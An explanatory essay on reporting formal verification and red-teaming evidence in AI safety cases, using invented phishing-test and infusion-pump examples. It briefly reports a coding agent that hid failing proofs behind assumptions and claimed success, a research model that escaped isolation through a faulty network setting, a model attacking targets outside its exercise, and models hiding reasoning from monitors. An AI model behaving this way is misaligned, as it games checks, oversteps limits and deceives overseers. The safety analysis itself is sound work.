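| Proved up to a bound | "No violation occurs within k steps, for inputs up to size s." | both bounds, how they compare with real use, whether a certificate exists |
| Failure rate bounded | "With 95% confidence, at most a fraction p of uses like those sampled violate the property." | source of the sample, unit counted, number of tests and failures, grader's error rate |
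| Not found by a described search | "Search S found no violation between these dates." | searcher, budget, instructions or seeds, what counted as a violation, success on a positive control |
| No answer | "We don't know whether the property holds." | number of cases, cause of each, time and memory limits, hardware |

Any result that depends on a numerical tolerance also needs the size of the tolerance.

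The wording for the first row follows Philipp, who reports a property as certified relative to a fixed specification and a "trust manifest". The manifest lists each parser, output routine and unproved assumption that the result depends on. A program compares the list of unproved assumptions with the code and raises an error if they differ. This check matters because a tool can accept a proof that assumes the difficult part. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that silenced failing proof obligations with such an assumption and then reported success. A "not certified" result carries no claim, so it doesn't mean that the property is false or even doubtful.

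The rows are ordered roughly by how much each kind of result can cover, but the order doesn't hold for every pair of results. A proof for the first five steps of a program that runs for months may be worth less than a million clean tests of whole runs. When a property has two results, the safety case should state both ("no violation within 50 steps, and none in 30,000 complete runs") rather than merge them into a stronger phrase such as "extensively verified". A bounded proof moves up the table only if someone shows that the bound is a completeness threshold or that the system can never run past it.

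### How much a clean test run allows a developer to say

Kaur divides the fourth row into further levels. The number of tests needed depends on the claim and on how often an unsafe system would fail. The figures assume that the tests are independent, that no failures occur, and that an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Claim | Unsafe system fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
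|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the system is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| An unsafe system would have passed less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A clean run of any length also gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. A developer with 520 clean tests can make the first three claims about failures that would occur once in 100 uses. For failures that would occur once in 10,000 uses, the same developer can claim only that the rate is below about one in 174. Kaur argues that the report should give this bound instead of saying that testers observed no harmful outputs.

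Kaur also provides a template for reporting red-teaming that found no violations, which a developer fills in once for each kind of harm and each model. The table groups the template's fields and gives example entries for an invented test of whether a model helps with phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords.

| Fields in the template | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of harm and the threat it represents | phishing messages for an inexperienced fraudster |
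| Procedure and unit of a trial | fixed list of requests; one request |
| Trials n, failures k, answers sampled per request | 520, 0, 1 |
| Correlation between related requests, effective number of trials | 0.1 within 26 families of 20; about 179 |
| Upper 95% bound, exact and adjusted for the families | 0.57%; about 1.1% |
| Smallest effect to detect, set in advance, and the chance of detecting it | a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models; 22.6% at best |
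| Evidence required, with the costs and starting odds behind it | a tenfold fall in the odds; release of an unsafe model is 10 times as bad as delay; even odds |
| Chance that a trial finds harm in an unsafe model (q₁) and in an acceptable one (q₀) | 1% and 0.5%, both assumed; no positive control |
| Evidence per trial, and likelihood ratio for the whole run | 0.0073 bits; 0.07 |
| Strongest claim the design supports | the odds have at least halved |
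| Similarity to requests in use | not measured |
| Consistency across rewordings, and success of new kinds of attack | not measured |
| Whether the harm may be too rare for testing to rule out | not at a rate of 1%; yes for rarer failures |

The entries on correlation change the conclusion. If the 520 requests were independent, the likelihood ratio of 0.07 would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 14, enough to meet the tenfold requirement. With a beta-binomial model of the families, the same run divides the odds by only about four. Given this correlation, an unsafe model would pass the run 5.9% of the time, so the run also narrowly fails the 5% standard. A reader could not learn either fact from "0 of 520" alone.

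The developer should write down the claim, the threshold and the list of harms before testing. Kaur recommends making this record public so that nobody can change it after seeing the results.

### A case with 1,000 properties

In this invented example, the manufacturer of an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein, uses a solver to check 1,000 properties of version 4.2 of the pump's control program, with a limit of 20 minutes each. The solver proves 850 with certificates that an independent checker accepts. It proves another 20 without certificates, because they involve arithmetic for which it can't produce them. It finds violations of 40, all of which the engineers reproduce on a real pump, and times out on the remaining 90.

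A hurried manager might write:

> Formal verification confirmed 95.6% of all decided properties. Our engineers have since repaired every violation, and the pump has no known safety faults.

The percentage is correct, since 870 of the 910 decided properties have proofs. But it leaves out the timeouts, which makes a weaker search look better. The solver proved 87% of all 1,000 properties. If its 20 unchecked proofs are right, between 87% and 96% of the properties hold. If the reader trusts only the certificates, the lower limit is 85%.

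The second sentence is worse because the solver checked the program before the 40 repairs, any of which could have broken something that used to work. The repaired version has "no known safety faults" mainly because nobody has looked for any in it.

Neither sentence shows which properties failed. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 are needed to show that the pump never gives an overdose, and the solver proved 112 of them with certificates, found 2 violated and timed out on 6. The eight unproved properties matter more than dozens of violations that only cause a misprinted log entry, yet a percentage counts them all equally.

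The engineers can learn more about the 90 timeouts before they write anything:

- For 60 properties, a bounded check proves that no violation occurs in the first 50 control cycles. The pump runs ten cycles a second, so this covers five seconds of an infusion that may last for hours.
- For 18, they simulate 30,000 infusions drawn at random from hospital records. The simulator watches for violations of all 18 properties at once and sees none. By the rule of three, at most one such infusion in 10,000 violates any of the 18. Separate 95% bounds for each property wouldn't support this joint claim at the same confidence.
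- Another 7 concern malformed network messages, which don't occur in the hospital records. A fuzzer sends two billion of them over 72 hours without causing a violation.
- For the last 5, the engineers have no suitable test.

A correct summary then takes more space:

> We checked 1,000 properties of control program 4.2, with a limit of 20 minutes each.
>
> - 850 hold under our specification, assuming that the components in the attached list work. An independent checker accepted a certificate for each.
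> - 20 hold according to the solver alone.
> - 40 fail. Two of these failures can cause an overdose.
> - 60 timed out but have no violation in the first five seconds of an infusion. Four of them concern overdoses.
> - 18 timed out. With 95% confidence, at most 1 in 10,000 infusions like those in our hospital records violates any of them.
> - 7 timed out, and a 72-hour fuzzing run found no violation of them.
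> - 5 timed out, and we don't know whether they hold. Two of them concern overdoses.
>
> Version 4.2 is not safe to use. These results do not apply to the repaired version.

The attached material would give the solver and checker versions, the hardware, the fuzzer's starting inputs and the simulator's record on pumps with known faults. Relying on the 20 unchecked proofs requires a judgement about how reliable the solver is. If one in a thousand of its proofs is wrong, and the errors are independent, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the 20 is wrong.

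The summary also helps the engineers decide what to do next. They could spend months trying to prove the six unresolved overdose properties, or they could add a small valve controller that cuts off the flow above a set rate, whatever the main program does. They could probably prove much more about such a small component, and the overdose claim would then depend on the controller and on its rate limit being right for the patient.

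### What AI developers publish

Published results from AI laboratories often omit the numbers needed for even the first step of such an analysis. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models, including the Claude 2 model card, and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials behind a harm rate. None gave the information on related tests that a reader needs to interpret the numbers. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and some newer results are more complete. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its exercise in 60 of 499 runs, which is enough to calculate an interval.

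Companies' general commitments are often vague too. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified. A safety case needs a stated tolerance so that readers can judge whether an upper bound of one in 174 is low enough. It also needs an open-ended search, because otherwise "no violation found" covers only the harms on the company's list. The scores reflect only written commitments, and actual practice may be better or worse.

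A company that adopted its peers' best commitment on each criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues conclude that much higher scores are feasible now, though they acknowledge that AI risk management is young compared with the industries they used as a standard.

The EU AI Act gives these documents some legal weight. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, the code requires them to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for risk management. OpenAI's public summary of its framework under the code commits the company to pre-set performance levels that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold, and to further evidence from expert red-teaming and outside evaluations. OpenAI also records why it considers a remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable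 conditions under which that justification may stop holding. Those conditions are close to the expiry date that a null result needs. But a general commitment doesn't show how much effort went into a particular test, so that information has to be reported with the result.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out protections for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's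 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

Outside assessors could supply some of the missing detail. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, conflict-of-interest rules and a dispute process. Assessors with this kind of access could check how many separate attempts a red team made, which readers of a system card usually can't.

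Companies that build on these models have a similar problem. In 2026, Barrett and colleagues studied a fictional robot manufacturer that wanted an AI agent to write its safety-critical code. They found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the model to use as part of its own, but frontier developers don't currently provide one.

### Should confidence be a number?

Barrett and colleagues separate a claim from the confidence in it, using the example of a weather forecaster who says "it will be sunny tomorrow, and I am 95% confident". A safety case can make a strong claim, such as "this system poses no cyber risk", with low confidence, or a weaker one, such as "the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most 1%", with higher confidence. A decision-maker who sees only the claim can't tell whether it is well supported or a guess.

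Numbers also expose how quickly doubts accumulate. Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to be true. They combined the confidence in each component in two ways:

- **Product:** Multiply the seven probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. For 95% overall, each must be about 0.95^(1/7), or 99.3%.
- **Sum of doubts:** Add the seven probabilities of error. For a total of 5%, each can be at most 5%/7, or 0.7%, which again means 99.3% confidence.

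If a reviewer were 95% confident in each of seven components, multiplying those confidences would give only 70%, and adding up the doubts would guarantee only 65%. This is hard to see in a written argument that describes each of the seven claims as "well-supported". A full safety case has many more than seven components, although several independent arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it.

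The objection is that nobody knows how to arrive at 99.3% for a claim such as "the evaluators brought out the model's full ability". The forecaster's 95% comes from a record of past forecasts, but safety cases about new AI models have no comparable record. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on confidence. To make the estimates reproducible, they tried a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, using language models as the experts. Reproducibility is an improvement, but a panel of similar models could repeat the same mistake every time.

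A safety case can also wrongly combine numbers of different kinds. The 95% in an upper confidence bound is how often the test procedure gives a bound that holds, while a reviewer's 90% for "the test requests resemble real ones" is a personal judgement. Their product, 85.5%, can be mistaken for the probability that the system is safe, but calculating that probability from test results also requires a prior belief about the system.

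Other industries partly avoid the problem with standards. Barrett and colleagues point to DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for electronics in cars, which can specify how much assurance a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers must decide for themselves when they have done enough assurance work.

Numbers are easiest to justify when they come from a count or a calculation, such as the number of clean tests or the success rate on a positive control. Rough numbers for judgements still help in deciding which doubt to investigate first, since that only requires knowing which is largest. A single percentage for the whole safety case is much harder to defend. As a limited alternative, Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece of evidence could change a belief, and rejecting any case that claims more confidence than all its evidence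 could provide. Kaur hasn't worked out how these limits combine and isn't sure the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

### Does a claim about catastrophe need a proof?

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise that harm is impossible.

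The main argument for requiring proof is that no practical set of tests can show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. A proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, and it remains valid when better attackers appear. Proofs have also become much easier to produce, as Philipp's AI-written checkers illustrate.

Critics object that describing the world is the difficult part. "No overdose" translates fairly directly into a limit on a pump's flow, but "this model won't help anyone cause a catastrophe" would require a formal account of what people might do with its answers, which nobody has. A proof based on an incomplete account could be worse than no proof if it made people stop looking for other problems. Verifiers are also far from handling a whole language model.

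The alternative is to combine several imperfect protections. OpenAI's plan has four: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. If one fails, the others should prevent or limit the harm. 日本時事新聞 describes how isolation failed in September 2026, when a research model exploited a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It has since added two independent layers of blocking and a control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

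The incident supports both sides, because a second layer caught what the first had let through, but the response was slow enough that a more harmful action could have finished before anyone stopped it. The strength of layered defenses also depends on whether the layers fail independently. If four layers each miss one dangerous action in ten and fail independently, one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 1% of dangerous actions have some feature that defeats every layer, such as coming from a model that hides its reasoning from the monitor and behaves well in tests, about one in 100 gets through. To claim the smaller figure, a developer needs evidence that these shared failures are rarer than one in 10,000, which is as hard to establish by testing as the original claim.

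A safety case can use both approaches. The isolation around a model is ordinary software and network configuration, which is much closer to what current verifiers can handle than the model itself. Trying to prove that no message can leave the research network would have exposed the faulty setting, if the engineers had included address lookups in their description of the network. The model's behaviour would still need red-teaming and monitoring, because no specification covers every way it could do harm.
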